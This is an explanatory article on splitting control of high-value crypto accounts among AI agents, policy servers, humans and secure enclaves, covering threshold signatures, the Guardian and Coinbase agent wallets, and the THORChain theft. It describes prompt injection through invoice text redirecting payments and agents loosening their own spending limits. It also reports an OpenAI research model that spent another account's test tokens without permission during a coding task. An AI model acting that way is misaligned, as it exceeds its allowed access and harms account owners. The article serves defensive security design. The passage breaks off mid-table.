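# Dividing control of high-value accounts among AI agents and key-holding hardware, and how such arrangements fail

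## How control of an account can be divided

Dividing control of an account means that no party can move the money alone. Businesses have long done this by having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it before the bank sends it. The same issue now arises with AI agents, which are software systems that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools. Developers give some agents tools that send payments or sign transfers, and if an agent can do so alone, the safety of the whole balance depends on one piece of software.

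### What it means to control an account

Controlling an account means being able to produce an authorisation that the account's keeper will accept. A bank accepts a password together with a code from a telephone, or a signature that matches the one on file. It may also use its judgement to hold back an odd transfer and ring the customer, and it can sometimes recall a payment. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly without a bank, so nobody rings the customer about an odd transfer. Ordinarily, a transfer only needs a valid signature made with the account's private key, which is a long secret number.

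Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, calls authorisation by private key a bearer asset, meaning that it works for whoever holds it, like a banknote. Anyone who copies the key has the same power as the owner, and the network will not reverse a transfer once it is final. By contrast, the owner of an ordinary online service can limit or withdraw a program's access. Newer accounts reduce the risk a little. Under ERC-4337, a standard for accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, the account runs its own program to decide which transfers to accept, which Algithami says separates authorisation from ownership of a key. The owner can then require two signatures or set a daily limit, but anyone who can rewrite the program also controls the account.

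An agent with sole use of an account's only key is a single point of failure. An outsider can deceive it into paying the wrong party, or it can make a mistake on its own, such as inventing an account number. A thief can also copy the key and bypass the agent. Any one of these events is enough to cause a loss, so if each is rare, the owner's risk is roughly the sum of their probabilities. An agent that only reads balances or drafts payments for someone else to sign does not carry this risk in the same form.

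### Separation of duties

Separation of duties, a remedy older than computers, means arranging a task so that no single party can both start and complete a sensitive action. Accountants apply it by having different people authorise a transaction, hold the asset, keep the records and later check the records against the asset. For example, a clerk who receives customers' cheques should not also approve writing off their debts, since he could pocket a cheque and then write off the debt it was meant to pay. People's roles can also vary between transactions. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, provided he never issues a cheque for a voucher he prepared. Security researchers call this dynamic separation of duties.

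Dual control is a narrower rule that requires two parties to act before a sensitive action takes effect. The payment-card industry applies it to cryptographic keys. Under the definition in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Dual Control*, no one person may use a key alone, and people who handle a key by hand must split knowledge of it among themselves. Minuteman missile crews use two launch keys, whose slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. In the banking version, called maker-checker, one employee creates a transaction and another confirms it.

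Saltzer and Schroeder stated the idea clearly for computing in 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They credited the observation to Roger Needham, who made it in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is sturdier than one that needs a single key, because the owner can keep the keys in different places and make different people, organisations or programs responsible for them. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to get past the lock. Nearly the same three events threaten an agent with a single key.

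Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, turned the accountants' practice of dividing duties into a formal model for computer security. The US Department of Defense had written criteria for keeping classified information secret, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about integrity, meaning whether their records and assets stay correct. In their model, a user can change a protected record only through an approved program, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records. Whoever draws up the list must assign conflicting steps, such as ordering goods and authorising payment for them, to different people. A person who certifies a program may not run it.

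The paper prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings appear in the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also drew a practical objection from Nash and Poland, who examined a commercial product that many firms used to protect financial transactions. The product separated duties under a sensible and well-defined policy, but it met neither the defence department's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules. Dividing control is therefore different from conforming to a model, and an owner who wants control divided has to examine the particular system.

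The current American catalogue of controls is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Control AC-5 in the 2020 edition requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights that keep them separate. NIST adds two points that matter for payment systems. People who administer access rights should not also administer the audit of those rights, and an organisation should look across all its systems, because a breach of separation can span several. A related control, AC-3(2), covers dual authorisation and suggests rotating the duty among people to reduce the risk of collusion.

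All of this assumes that the duties are divided among people. AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, and its stated benefit is a lower risk of wrongdoing "without collusion". Collusion is hard for two employees, who must find each other, trust each other and risk dismissal or prison. Two agents can fail together without colluding, because one misleading document can steer both. Standards bodies have begun to address agents separately. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes adapting the catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance with five other government bodies on adopting agents.

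### The technical parts

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key produced the signature for exactly that message, and any change to the message makes the signature invalid. A valid signature is evidence that someone or something used the key, but not that the signer understood the message or was right to sign it.

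A transfer from a multisignature account needs signatures from a set number of separate keys. The ledger, or the account's own program, counts the signatures and rejects any transfer that has too few, so no party can get around the requirement by persuasion.

A threshold signature achieves a similar result through cryptography. Each party holds a key share, a piece of the signing key that is useless alone, and enough of the parties together can compute one ordinary signature without assembling the whole key. This is a form of multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. The network receives only the ordinary signature and cannot determine how many parties took part or whether they were really separate.

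A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area protected by the processor. The rest of the machine should not be able to read its memory, even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. An owner can keep the key and run the signing software inside the enclave. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which code is running in the enclave or where a key was made, so a remote party doesn't have to rely on the operator's claims.

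A hardware security module, an older solution to the same problem, is a separate, tamper-resistant device that creates keys, stores them and signs with them internally, so that they never leave it in readable form. Like the enclave, it protects keys from being copied, but it does not prevent misuse by a program that has permission to request signatures. If an agent with that permission is deceived into requesting a bad payment, the module will sign it.

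A policy engine is fixed program code that allows or refuses transactions by stated rules, such as a limit of $500 a day or a list of permitted payees. Because it does not interpret language, flattery and urgency have no effect on it, but it also cannot detect that an invoice from a permitted payee is for goods that never arrived. The list should name who may receive money rather than who may not. Saltzer and Schroeder, who call this principle fail-safe defaults, reason that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon report, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

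Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in an agent's input and that the agent treats as an instruction. A language model receives its owner's orders and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words are the owner's orders. A line in an invoice reading "our bank details have changed, please settle today" may be enough to redirect a payment. The attacker needs no password or key, and the resulting payment has a valid signature.

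### Work, authority and key

An owner can divide the work, the authority and the key separately, and it is easy to divide one and mistakenly assume that the others are divided too. The work is reading, matching, drafting and sending. The authority is the power to approve or refuse. The key is used to produce the signature that the bank or ledger accepts.

A small wholesaler might use two agents to pay its suppliers from a blockchain account. An invoice agent reads incoming invoices and prepares payments, and a payments agent holds the only key and signs and sends whatever it receives. Although the work is divided, a false invoice that deceives the invoice agent will still cost the wholesaler money, as it would with one agent. An intruder who takes over the payments agent can send payments without an invoice, so the wholesaler now has two single points of failure instead of one.

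The wholesaler can divide the authority by having the payments agent compare each payment with the original purchase order and refuse any that does not match. This gives the wholesaler a fair chance of stopping the false invoice. But if the key is in a file on a server that both agents can read, an intruder who controls the invoice agent can sign a transfer and submit it to the network without anyone's approval. The approval requirement exists only in the agents' instructions, and the ledger checks only the signature.

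The wholesaler might instead put the money in a multisignature account, with one key for each agent, and let the payments agent add its signature automatically. The authority to approve payments is then still undivided, because the payments agent signs whatever the other agent has signed. A thief who steals only one key can't take the money, but the false invoice still gets paid.

| What the wholesaler divides | False invoice deceives the invoice agent | Intruder controls the invoice agent | Intruder controls the payments agent |
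|---|---|---|---|
| Work only | Money lost | Money lost | Money lost |
| Work and authority, with one key that both can read | Depends on the payments agent's check | Money lost | Money lost |
| Work and key, with an automatic second signature | Money lost | Money lost | Money safe |
| Work, authority and key | Depends on the payments agent's check | Depends on the payments agent's check | Money safe |

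The effective threshold of an arrangement is the smallest number of separately controlled parties whose compromise is enough to move the funds. It is two only where the wholesaler has divided both the authority and the key. The other arrangements in the table have a threshold of one, even though they all have two agents and one arrangement also has two keys.

Even the full division needs approval binding, which means tying an approval to the exact action approved so that it cannot authorise a different one. If the payments agent approves "invoice 4471" and the invoice agent fills in the recipient's account number afterwards, the approval covers whatever number the invoice agent enters. Signing the finished transaction prevents this, because the signature is valid only for that transaction. The approver must also have examined the same transaction that it signs.

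Control also depends on who can change the arrangement. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user, O'Hara, and a file. One must ask whether O'Hara may open the file, but also whether he may change the list of people who may open it, and whether he may change the list of people who may change that list. If the wholesaler has an administrator who can replace both agents' keys, or switch off the comparison with purchase orders, that person has full control of the account despite having no role in the payment process, and the effective threshold is one again.

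### When two checks fail together

If two checks each miss one bad payment in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in ten thousand. But the misses may not be independent, because the wholesaler's agents may use the same language model, read the same doctored invoice and run on the same server. A single event or weakness could then defeat several supposedly separate checks at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

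Let c be the chance that a common cause defeats both checks, and let p be the chance that each check fails for reasons of its own when no common cause is present. With chance c both fail together. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − c, they fail independently, with chance p × p. So

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c)p²

With p = 0.01 and c = 0, both checks fail in 0.0001 of cases, or one in ten thousand, as in the simple calculation. If a common cause makes both fail in one case out of two hundred (c = 0.005), the result is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001, or about 0.0051, which is some 51 times higher. Under the same assumptions, one check alone would fail in about 0.015 of cases, counting both the common cause and its own mistakes. Adding the second check therefore cuts the risk to about a third, though the owner may have been counting on a hundredth.

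Once c is much larger than p², improving the checks or adding more of the same kind barely lowers the result. Halving each check's own error rate to 0.005 lowers it only from 0.00510 to 0.00502, and adding a third check open to the same common cause lowers it to 0.00500. Halving c to 0.0025 instead lowers it to 0.0026.

These values are illustrative, and c is hard to estimate for a real pair of agents. An estimate from ordinary operation will probably be too low for an account worth robbing. Accidents happen by chance, but a thief looks for a weakness that the checks share and, after finding one, can use it on every attempt.

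Differences between the checks lower c. NIST gives a concrete standard in its rules for filters, the programs that inspect data passing between networks of different security levels. Two filters are independent if they use different code and different supporting libraries and run as separate processes. NIST's example is a pair of image filters with libraries from different vendors. Two agents with different instructions but the same underlying model would fall well short of that standard, since they share the part most open to deception. Pairing an agent with a policy engine comes closer because text that misleads the model has no effect on a spending limit, though the agent and the engine may still share a server or an administrator.

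Dividing control can also make an account unavailable more often. If each of two parties is unavailable 1% of the time, and their outages are unrelated, both are available 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, and an account that needs both is blocked for the other 1.99%. Over a year that is about 174 hours, compared with 88 for one party. A blocked account can cause harm when a payment is urgent, and NIST tells organisations to consider this risk before they require dual authorisation for actions that may be needed immediately for public safety. Reducing common causes of failure can increase the blocked time. Two agents on the same server tend to go down together, which keeps the blocked time nearer 1%, while moving them to separate machines with separate operators lowers c but raises the blocked time towards 1.99%. Designers often respond by requiring only some of the parties, such as two out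 of three.

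## A key split between an agent, a policy server and a human

Guardian Wallet, an open-source wallet for AI agents, requires two of three parties to sign each payment. The agent holds one key share, a server that checks spending rules holds another, and the human owner holds the third. *Guardian*, the paper that describes the design, calls the server the "governor" and the human the "sovereign". Agentokratia (2026), the company behind the wallet, released it in February. The company renamed itself AgentaOS the following month and now also offers a hosted platform (AgentaOS, 2026).

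Any two of the three parties can sign, but the paper describes a different use for each pair. In normal operation, the agent requests a payment, the governor checks it, and the two sign without involving a person. The governor and the human can sign together as a manual override, which the owner starts from a browser. The agent and the human can sign together as an emergency bypass, which AgentaOS's documentation lists for when the server is down or the owner wants to go around it.

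The governor is a policy engine that also holds a key share. In its announcement, Agentokratia counts 15 rules and mentions spending limits, daily budgets and approved recipients. Guardian's agent needs either the governor or the human to help it produce a transaction that the blockchain will accept, so it can't simply ignore a refusal, as an agent that could read the only key could in the earlier wholesaler example.

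### Splitting the key

Cryptographers call the underlying method secret sharing. It splits a secret number into pieces so that a chosen count of them is enough to recover it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. In a two-out-of-three split, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party holds one point on that line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point lies on many lines.

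The arithmetic runs modulo a fixed number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Ethereum wallets use a number with 78 digits, but an example modulo 11 works the same way. There, 13 becomes 2 and −1 becomes 10. Suppose that the key is 7 and the line is f(z) = 7 + 3z. The shares are then:

- agent: f(1) = 10
- governor: f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- human: f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

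The agent's share alone leaves every key possible. A share of 10 fits a key of 7 with a slope of 3, but it also fits a key of 0 with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for all eleven values. A second share determines the key. A line changes by the same amount at every step, so f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2). The agent's share therefore has a weight of 2 and the governor's a weight of −1. With shares of 10 and 2, this gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

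For any two parties i and j, the weight of party i is λᵢ = j / (j − i). This gives weights of 7 and 5 for the agent and the human, and 3 and −2 for the governor and the human. (Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which becomes 1.)

In practice, no single party chooses the line, because that party would know the key. In the usual solution, which the wallet maker MetaMask describes in its documentation, each party chooses a line and sends every other party one point from it. Each party then adds up its points, and the sums lie on a master line whose starting height is the key. If the three lines are 1 + 5z, 4 + z and 2 + 8z, they add up to 7 + 14z, which is 7 + 3z modulo 11. The key is 7, and no party knows it because none knows all three lines.

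The parties can also replace their shares without changing the key. Suppose they move to the line 7 + 6z, which gives new shares of 2, 8 and 3. A thief who took the agent's old share, 10, and later takes the governor's new share, 8, will calculate 2 × 10 − 8 = 12, which becomes 1, the wrong key. If the parties replace their shares regularly, a thief must steal two shares from the same period to get the key.

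Each party has to check that the others contributed straight lines. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed that in several implementations, one dishonest party could secretly raise the number of shares needed to sign. In the example, a party that adds z² turns the line into the curve 7 + 3z + z², with shares of 0, 6 and 3. The agent and the governor would then compute 2 × 0 − 6, which becomes 5, so their signatures would be invalid. The dishonest party steals nothing, but money sent to the account is stuck unless all three cooperate, and a curve with more terms would lock out even all three. Software can reject contributions with too many terms. The owner can also have each pair sign a trial payment before depositing a large sum.

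### Signing without assembling the key

A wallet that put the key together for each signature would bring back the single point of failure, if only for a moment. With threshold signing, each party instead does its part of the calculation and shares only the result. Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, show this most simply. The signer combines the key x with a nonce k, a secret random number for one signature only, and a challenge e, a number computed from the message and a public form of the nonce. The signature is s = k + ex. Because this involves only adding secrets and multiplying them by known numbers, each party can compute a partial signature from its own share xᵢ and its own piece of the nonce kᵢ:

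sᵢ = kᵢ + eλᵢxᵢ

Let the agent's nonce share be 4, the governor's 5 and the challenge 3. Then:

- agent: 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, which becomes 9
- governor: 5 + 3 × (−1) × 2 = −1, which becomes 10
- sum: 9 + 10 = 19, which becomes 8

A single signer with the whole key and nonce would compute 9 + 3 × 7 = 30, which also reduces to 8. The agent's partial signature does not reveal the agent's key share, because the governor doesn't know the nonce share of 4 that masks it.

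The network can check the signature without knowing any of these secrets. In a small example using powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after 11 steps, the public key is 2⁷, or 13. The agent and the governor publish 2⁴ and 2⁵, or 16 and 9, and multiply them to get the public nonce, 6. The network then confirms that 2⁸ equals 6 × 13³, since both are 3 modulo 23. Anyone could find the secret key by trial with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with numbers of the size used in real systems. Real protocols also stop a party from choosing its nonce share based on the shares others have published.

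Ethereum's ordinary accounts use a different type of signature, ECDSA, which is harder to split. Its formula is s = k⁻¹(m + rx), where m comes from the message and r from the public nonce. The signer has to multiply two secrets, the key and the inverse of the nonce, and the parties hold both of them only in pieces. If the agent holds a₁ and b₁ and the governor holds a₂ and b₂, then

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

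Each party can compute one of these products alone, but the two in the middle each need a secret from both.

CGGMP, the protocol that Guardian uses, computes the mixed products under encryption. An example from THORChain, a network that exchanges cryptocurrencies between blockchains, shows the same step in an older protocol, GG20. One party encrypts its secret, 4, and sends it to the other, which multiplies the encrypted number by its own secret, 23, and adds a random mask of 11 without decrypting anything. The first party decrypts the result and gets 103, while the second keeps −11. The two numbers add up to 92, which is 4 × 23, and neither party has learned the other's secret.

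The encryption scheme, Paillier, is secure only if each party's public encryption key is the product of two large prime numbers. A dishonest party could publish a defective key or encrypt a number far outside the permitted range. CGGMP therefore requires zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. The Schnorr version needs far fewer of these proofs.

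### What Guardian's timings measure

In *Guardian*'s tests, key generation took 1 second, signing took a median of 1.1 seconds, and the policy check added less than 2 milliseconds. Leaving out the check would therefore save an owner less than 0.2% of the signing time.

The signing test ran on one computer, so its timing leaves out network delay between the parties. Nillion's *Improving threshold ECDSA and its applications to AI Agents* describes a version of CGGMP as close to a standard, and that version needs four rounds of messages. If each round takes a tenth of a second to cross a network, the four add about 0.4 seconds. The key-generation figure also leaves out the slowest preparation, because the test used "pre-computed auxiliary data". In CGGMP this data includes the Paillier keys, and THORChain says that finding the large primes for such a key can take up to a few minutes. An owner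 does this only when setting up an account, but a company that opens thousands of agent accounts would notice the delay.

The median also doesn't show how long the slower signatures took, only that half took more than 1.1 seconds. None of the figures measures security. One intruder can reach all three key shares if they are on the same computer, and a fast policy check may still have poor rules.

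### When a party fails or an intruder takes it over

The table applies when the three parties are on separate machines under separate control, but Agentokratia tells owners who run the software themselves that they hold all three shares.

| Party or pair | An intruder takes it over | It goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Can obtain any payment that the rules allow | No automatic payments, but the governor and the human can sign |
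| Governor | Cannot pay alone, but can approve everything the agent requests | No policy checks, but the agent and the human can sign |
| Human | Can obtain whatever the governor signs for the human, and everything if the human's login can change the rules | Automatic payments continue, with no override or bypass |
| Agent and governor | All the money | Nobody can sign |
| Governor and human | All the money | Nobody can sign |
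| Agent and human | All the money, with no policy check | Nobody can sign |

The design protects the owner best when only the agent fails. If the rules allow $500 a day, an intruder who controls the agent can take up to $500 a day until someone notices, and a list of approved recipients restricts the intruder further. The same limits apply if a false invoice deceives the agent or a thief steals its key share.

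A compromised governor is harder to notice. It cannot start a payment, so the account may run normally for months. But the checks are gone, so the next false invoice that deceives the agent can empty the account, even if the intruder has not taken over the agent.

Agentokratia (2026) compares its wallet with two rivals and claims that an agent cannot override the rules even after a prompt injection. The founder, who wrote the comparison, tells readers to assume bias and check his claims. This one is plausible as long as the agent can reach the governor only to request payments. However, the company's command-line program has a command that replaces the rules with those in a file. If the owner logs in on a machine where the agent can run commands, a prompt injection might lead the agent to loosen its own limits, unless the server demands a credential the agent lacks. The tools the company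 supplies to AI assistants do not include that command, so they are a safer way to connect an agent.

Those tools can sign messages and structured data. On Ethereum, a signed message can let another party withdraw tokens later. A rule that only limits the size of transfers would miss such a permission, so a governor has to understand what each message authorises.

The third party makes the account more available. With the unrelated 1% outages assumed earlier, at least two parties are online 99.97% of the time, so the account is blocked for about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 174 hours for a two-party account that needs both. But automatic payments still need both the agent and the governor, so they stop for the same 174 hours unless a person steps in. If two parties permanently lose their shares and have no backups, the money can't be recovered.

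The bypass also gives an intruder a reason to take the governor offline, and flooding the server with traffic may be enough to do that without breaking into it. If the owner then uses the bypass to keep the business running, only a person in a hurry is left to check a compromised agent's requests.

### Whether the pairs carry different authority

*Guardian* calls the wallet "role-gated", meaning that what the wallet allows depends on which pair signs. The mathematics alone does not support this. The next table repeats the example for all three pairs, with nonce shares of 4 and 5 and a challenge of 3 each time.

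| Pair | Weights | Partial signatures | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and governor | 2 and −1 | 9 and 10 | 8 |
| Agent and human | 7 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 8 |
| Governor and human | 3 and −2 | 0 and 8 | 8 |

Any of the three pairs can produce a valid signature, which carries the full authority of the account. Signatures differ because each uses a new nonce, but the differences don't show which pair signed. Ethereum therefore cannot apply a $500 limit to the agent and the governor and a higher limit to the human and the governor.

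The pairs differ in the conditions under which each party uses its share. The governor's software does not use its share until a payment passes the rules, and the human's share stays locked until the human uses a passkey, a login credential stored on a device. These controls are only as strong as the software and the people who administer it. Dfns' *Introducing Governance Engine*, which advertises a product, says that if someone can tamper with a wallet's policies and permissions, sound cryptography will carry out an illegitimate instruction. Agentokratia lets the owner override the rules from a dashboard, so whoever gets into the dashboard may not need the human's share.

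Approval binding also depends on the governor's software. In the Schnorr example, the challenge of 3 comes from the message, so the governor has to compute it from the transaction it checked rather than accept one from the agent. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a company white paper, proposes a general form of this safeguard. The approvers sign off on a digest of the complete transaction, and the wallet recomputes the digest just before signing and rejects any mismatch.

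The paper somewhat overstates its contrast with other wallets. IPTF, an Ethereum group that writes guidance for institutions, notes that departments such as operations, compliance and treasury typically hold the key shares in institutional wallets. OpenAgents, a platform for AI agents, plans a similar split among an agent, a policy signer and a recovery share. Guardian adds a documented use for each pair of shares in a wallet that an agent runs.

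Other designs close the gap that the bypass leaves. In Cobo's *MPC Model*, the agent can sign only with Cobo, a custody company, and so can the owner's telephone. Every signature therefore needs Cobo, which checks the policy. Nobody can sign while Cobo is down, whereas Guardian's owner can still sign during an outage. In Silence Laboratories' design, every machine with a key share checks the policy separately, and a refusal by any of them stops the signature. An intruder then has to defeat several checks, although a mistake in the policy would still affect all of them.

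*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes giving the shares to several copies of the same agent on different servers. The copies agree on a payment and then sign it together. This protects the money from an intruder who breaks into one server, and the owner needs no separate policy engine. But one false invoice can deceive all the copies, which is a common-cause failure. Guardian's split between a language model and fixed rules defends better against deception and needs only one copy of the agent.

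### Threshold signatures and multisignature accounts

A multisignature account would let the blockchain enforce the distinction that Guardian leaves to its server, because the account's program can check which keys signed. An owner could program the account to let the agent and the governor together spend up to $500 a day, let the governor and the human together spend any amount, and delay payments signed by the agent and the human by two days. A thief who broke into the governor's server could stop it from checking invoices, but could not raise the $500 limit unless the server could also change the account's program.

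The two methods also leave different evidence. A multisignature account records its signers on the blockchain, where an intruder cannot delete the record. After a theft from a threshold wallet, investigators have to work out who signed from the parties' own logs, which the intruder may have had access to. The methods also differ when a party is replaced. The owner of a multisignature account disables the old key by removing it from the program. Issuing new shares in a threshold wallet does not cancel the old ones. Two old shares from the same period still produce the key, so the owner depends on at least two of the parties having deleted theirs.

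Threshold signing has its own advantages. The account's program charges a fee for every rule it runs, while a threshold signature costs the same as any other signature. Threshold signing also works on any blockchain that accepts ECDSA, without a program to write and maintain for each one, and it keeps the arrangement private. OpenZeppelin's *Private State Management on Miden* points out that ordinary multisignature accounts expose operational details on the blockchain, from which a thief can learn how many keys to steal.

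For an agent that makes small, frequent payments, the lower fees may matter more than a public record of each signer. The record and the limits that the blockchain enforces are worth the higher fees for a large reserve. An owner can keep the reserve in a multisignature account and top up a threshold wallet from it for the agent's payments.

### BitForge, TSSHOCK and the THORChain theft

All of this assumes that the parties learn nothing about one another's shares while signing. In 2023, the custody company Fireblocks and the security firm Verichains disclosed two groups of flaws, named BitForge and TSSHOCK respectively, that broke this assumption in widely used threshold ECDSA software. The software accepted numbers from other parties without sufficient proof that they were properly formed, so a dishonest party could send defective numbers and learn the others' shares from their replies.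 Both attacks require only one compromised party, according to Rekt's *THORChain*, so a two-out-of-three wallet with such a flaw has an effective threshold of one.

At least one theft has since involved a flaw of this class. On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from one of THORChain's five vaults. Each vault has a threshold key shared among a group of nodes, which are computers run by the network's operators. An 18-node vault needs 12 of them to sign. According to THORChain, the thief had joined as an ordinary operator two days earlier and needed only one node to reconstruct the whole key. In July, THORChain traced the theft to three weaknesses in its copy of a signing library. One of them, a missing check on the Paillier key, is in the same class as BitForge and TSSHOCK.

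This is the victim's own account, but there is reason to believe it. THORChain's security team reproduced the attack. This took two cryptographers working around the clock with advanced AI models, even though they knew where to look. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* also attributes the loss to a flawed implementation of GG20.

People disagree about whether THORChain should have prevented it. QuillAudits, an auditing firm, says the library was three years behind on security releases and that this class of flaw had been public since 2023. THORChain replies that nobody had published this combination of weaknesses. On its own, the known flaw would have yielded useful information in about one in 131,000 signing sessions. THORChain's team had checked its software against BitForge and TSSHOCK in late 2025 and concluded that neither attack applied.

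Both accounts can be true, but THORChain's own findings support the auditors on whether updating would have prevented the theft. The library's maintainers had fixed two of the weaknesses in August 2023 and the last in 2024. THORChain says that fixing any one of them would have broken the attack, so the August 2023 release would have been enough. The team had asked whether the known attacks worked against its software rather than whether any of the required proofs were missing. Its caution about updating was partly reasonable, because changing cryptographic code can introduce new errors and the company had already arranged to replace GG20.

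The theft also bypassed THORChain's equivalent of a policy check. Before helping to sign a payment, each node confirms that the vault will still hold the correct balance afterwards. The thief had the complete key and could sign without the other nodes, so this check never ran. A second check, which compares the vault's balance with the network's records, detected the loss within minutes, but only after the money had left. Guardian's governor likewise could not stop a party that had learned a second share.

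THORChain's repairs add the missing proofs. When the nodes create a vault, each must now prove that its Paillier key is the product of exactly two primes. A defective key has at most about a one in 2⁸⁰ chance of passing all 80 of the proof's tests on any attempt. Each node must also prove that it knows two factors of suitable size. During signing, the software now uses random masks large enough to hide what they cover and rejects trivial values that would commit a party to nothing.

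The company is also starting to count failed signing sessions for each node. The thief's node had caused 864 failures in two and a half days, and each one looked like an ordinary fault. THORChain is considering vaults that need two signatures made with different cryptography, so that a flaw in one scheme would not be enough to steal the funds.

Peterson (2026) warned in *One bad node*, soon after the theft, that other organisations were running the same scheme. Guardian uses the newer CGGMP protocol, which includes proofs against defective Paillier keys, and AgentaOS says the underlying library has been audited. The wallet's owner still has to install security releases promptly, because the agent is the party most exposed to outsiders and an intruder on its machine can send any numbers. The governor takes part in every automatic payment, so it can also count failed sessions and stop signing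 after a few unexplained ones.

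## Agent wallets with keys in secure enclaves

An owner can also keep the key whole and store it in a secure enclave. Only the program in the enclave can use the key, so the agent has to ask it for every signature. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sells developers wallets that work this way, and on 11 February 2026 it launched a version for AI agents. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) promise to limit an agent's spending per session and per transaction, and to keep private keys from ever reaching the language model.

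Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* advertised the underlying wallets as having "no MPC, no key shards". There is only one key, so control is divided between an agent that chooses the payments and a fixed program that signs them.

### Why agents should not hold keys

In February 2026, Owockibot, an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, published the wallet's private keys, which cost about $2,100. A language model can repeat anything in its input, including files it has opened and output from commands it has run. An instruction to keep a key secret is just more input, which the model may not follow. Once a key is public, the owner has to move the money before someone else does. If an enclave holds the key and the agent can only request signatures, the agent can still leak its login credential, but the owner can cancel that credential.

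An enclave protects only the keys inside it. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a coding task without a funded wallet. It checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases and spent another account's test tokens without permission. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported the incident after OpenAI disclosed it in October. Locking the model's own wallet in an enclave would not have prevented it.

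### A payment from request to broadcast

To pay a supplier $400, the wholesaler's agent can connect to Coinbase in two ways. With the ready-made Agentic Wallet, the agent logs in with a code that Coinbase emails, then runs commands such as "send". A developer building a custom agent instead uses two credentials. An API key identifies the project to Coinbase's servers, and a Wallet Secret, itself a private key, authorises requests to the enclave.

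Coinbase has published more about the second way, in Coinbase's *Security* and in an AWS article by engineers from both companies. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, whose Nitro Enclaves run Coinbase's signing program. A payment goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The agent calls a payment tool with the supplier's address and the amount. The tool signs the request with the Wallet Secret, which the developer should keep where the agent cannot read it.
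2. **Authentication.** Coinbase's servers check the API key and pass the request to the enclave over a local channel, the only path in or out. The program inside, called the Secure Signer, verifies the Wallet Secret's signature.
3. **Policy check.** The Secure Signer confirms that the request has passed the owner's rules on matters such as the payee and the amount.
4. **Signing.** The enclave has no permanent storage, so Coinbase keeps the account's key outside it in encrypted form. The Secure Signer decrypts the key with the help of AWS's key service, signs the transaction and returns the result over the local channel.
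5. **Broadcast.** Coinbase screens the transfer against the US sanctions list and, if it finds no match, submits it to the blockchain.

The encryption in the fourth step has two layers. A separate data key encrypts each account's key, and AWS's key service encrypts the data keys with a master key. A thief who copies Coinbase's database therefore gets only encrypted keys. The key service helps decrypt them only after verifying, by attestation, that the request comes from an approved program.

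According to AWS, creating a wallet or signing inside the Secure Signer typically takes less than 200 milliseconds. This excludes the time the request takes to reach Coinbase and the blockchain's own delay.

The Wallet Secret has much of the power that the private key would otherwise have. Anyone who steals it together with the API key can request any payment that the rules allow. But the owner can delete the secret and create another without moving the account or its money. MetaMask recommends the same separation in its reference design, where one key identifies the agent and another controls the funds. Coinbase also lets developers export private keys in encrypted form. An exported key works without the enclave or its rules, so an agent should not have a credential that permits export.

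The Agentic Wallet's email login is easier to set up but relies on the security of a mailbox. Coinbase requires a six-digit code from the owner's email to log in. In its instructions for agents, Coinbase says that an agent with access to email can authenticate the wallet itself. An intruder who can read that mailbox can do the same. If the owner gives the agent the code instead, the agent needs a person's consent to log in, but not for each later payment.

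### Who can change the rules

The owner writes the policy as a set of rules that accept or reject particular operations. Changing the policy through software requires an API key with a specific permission to modify policies, and the owner can also create rules in Coinbase's web portal. Coinbase's *How CDP's Security Suite could prevent the next major crypto hack* recommends restricting what each API key may do and which internet addresses may use it. Without such restrictions, a deceived agent might loosen its own limits, as it might with Guardian's command-line program.

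The effect of a rule also depends on how Coinbase evaluates it, and that method has changed. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* describes a version in which the first matching rule determined the outcome, and Coinbase refused any request that matched no rule. In later documentation, a matching reject rule overrides a matching accept rule in the same policy, whatever their order. This prevents some mistakes, but Coinbase now accepts a request if no rule covers that type of operation.

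Suppose the wholesaler's only rule accepts the signing of transactions for up to 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to supplier A. Coinbase treats signing a transaction and signing and sending one as different operations, so the two versions give different results:

| Request | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
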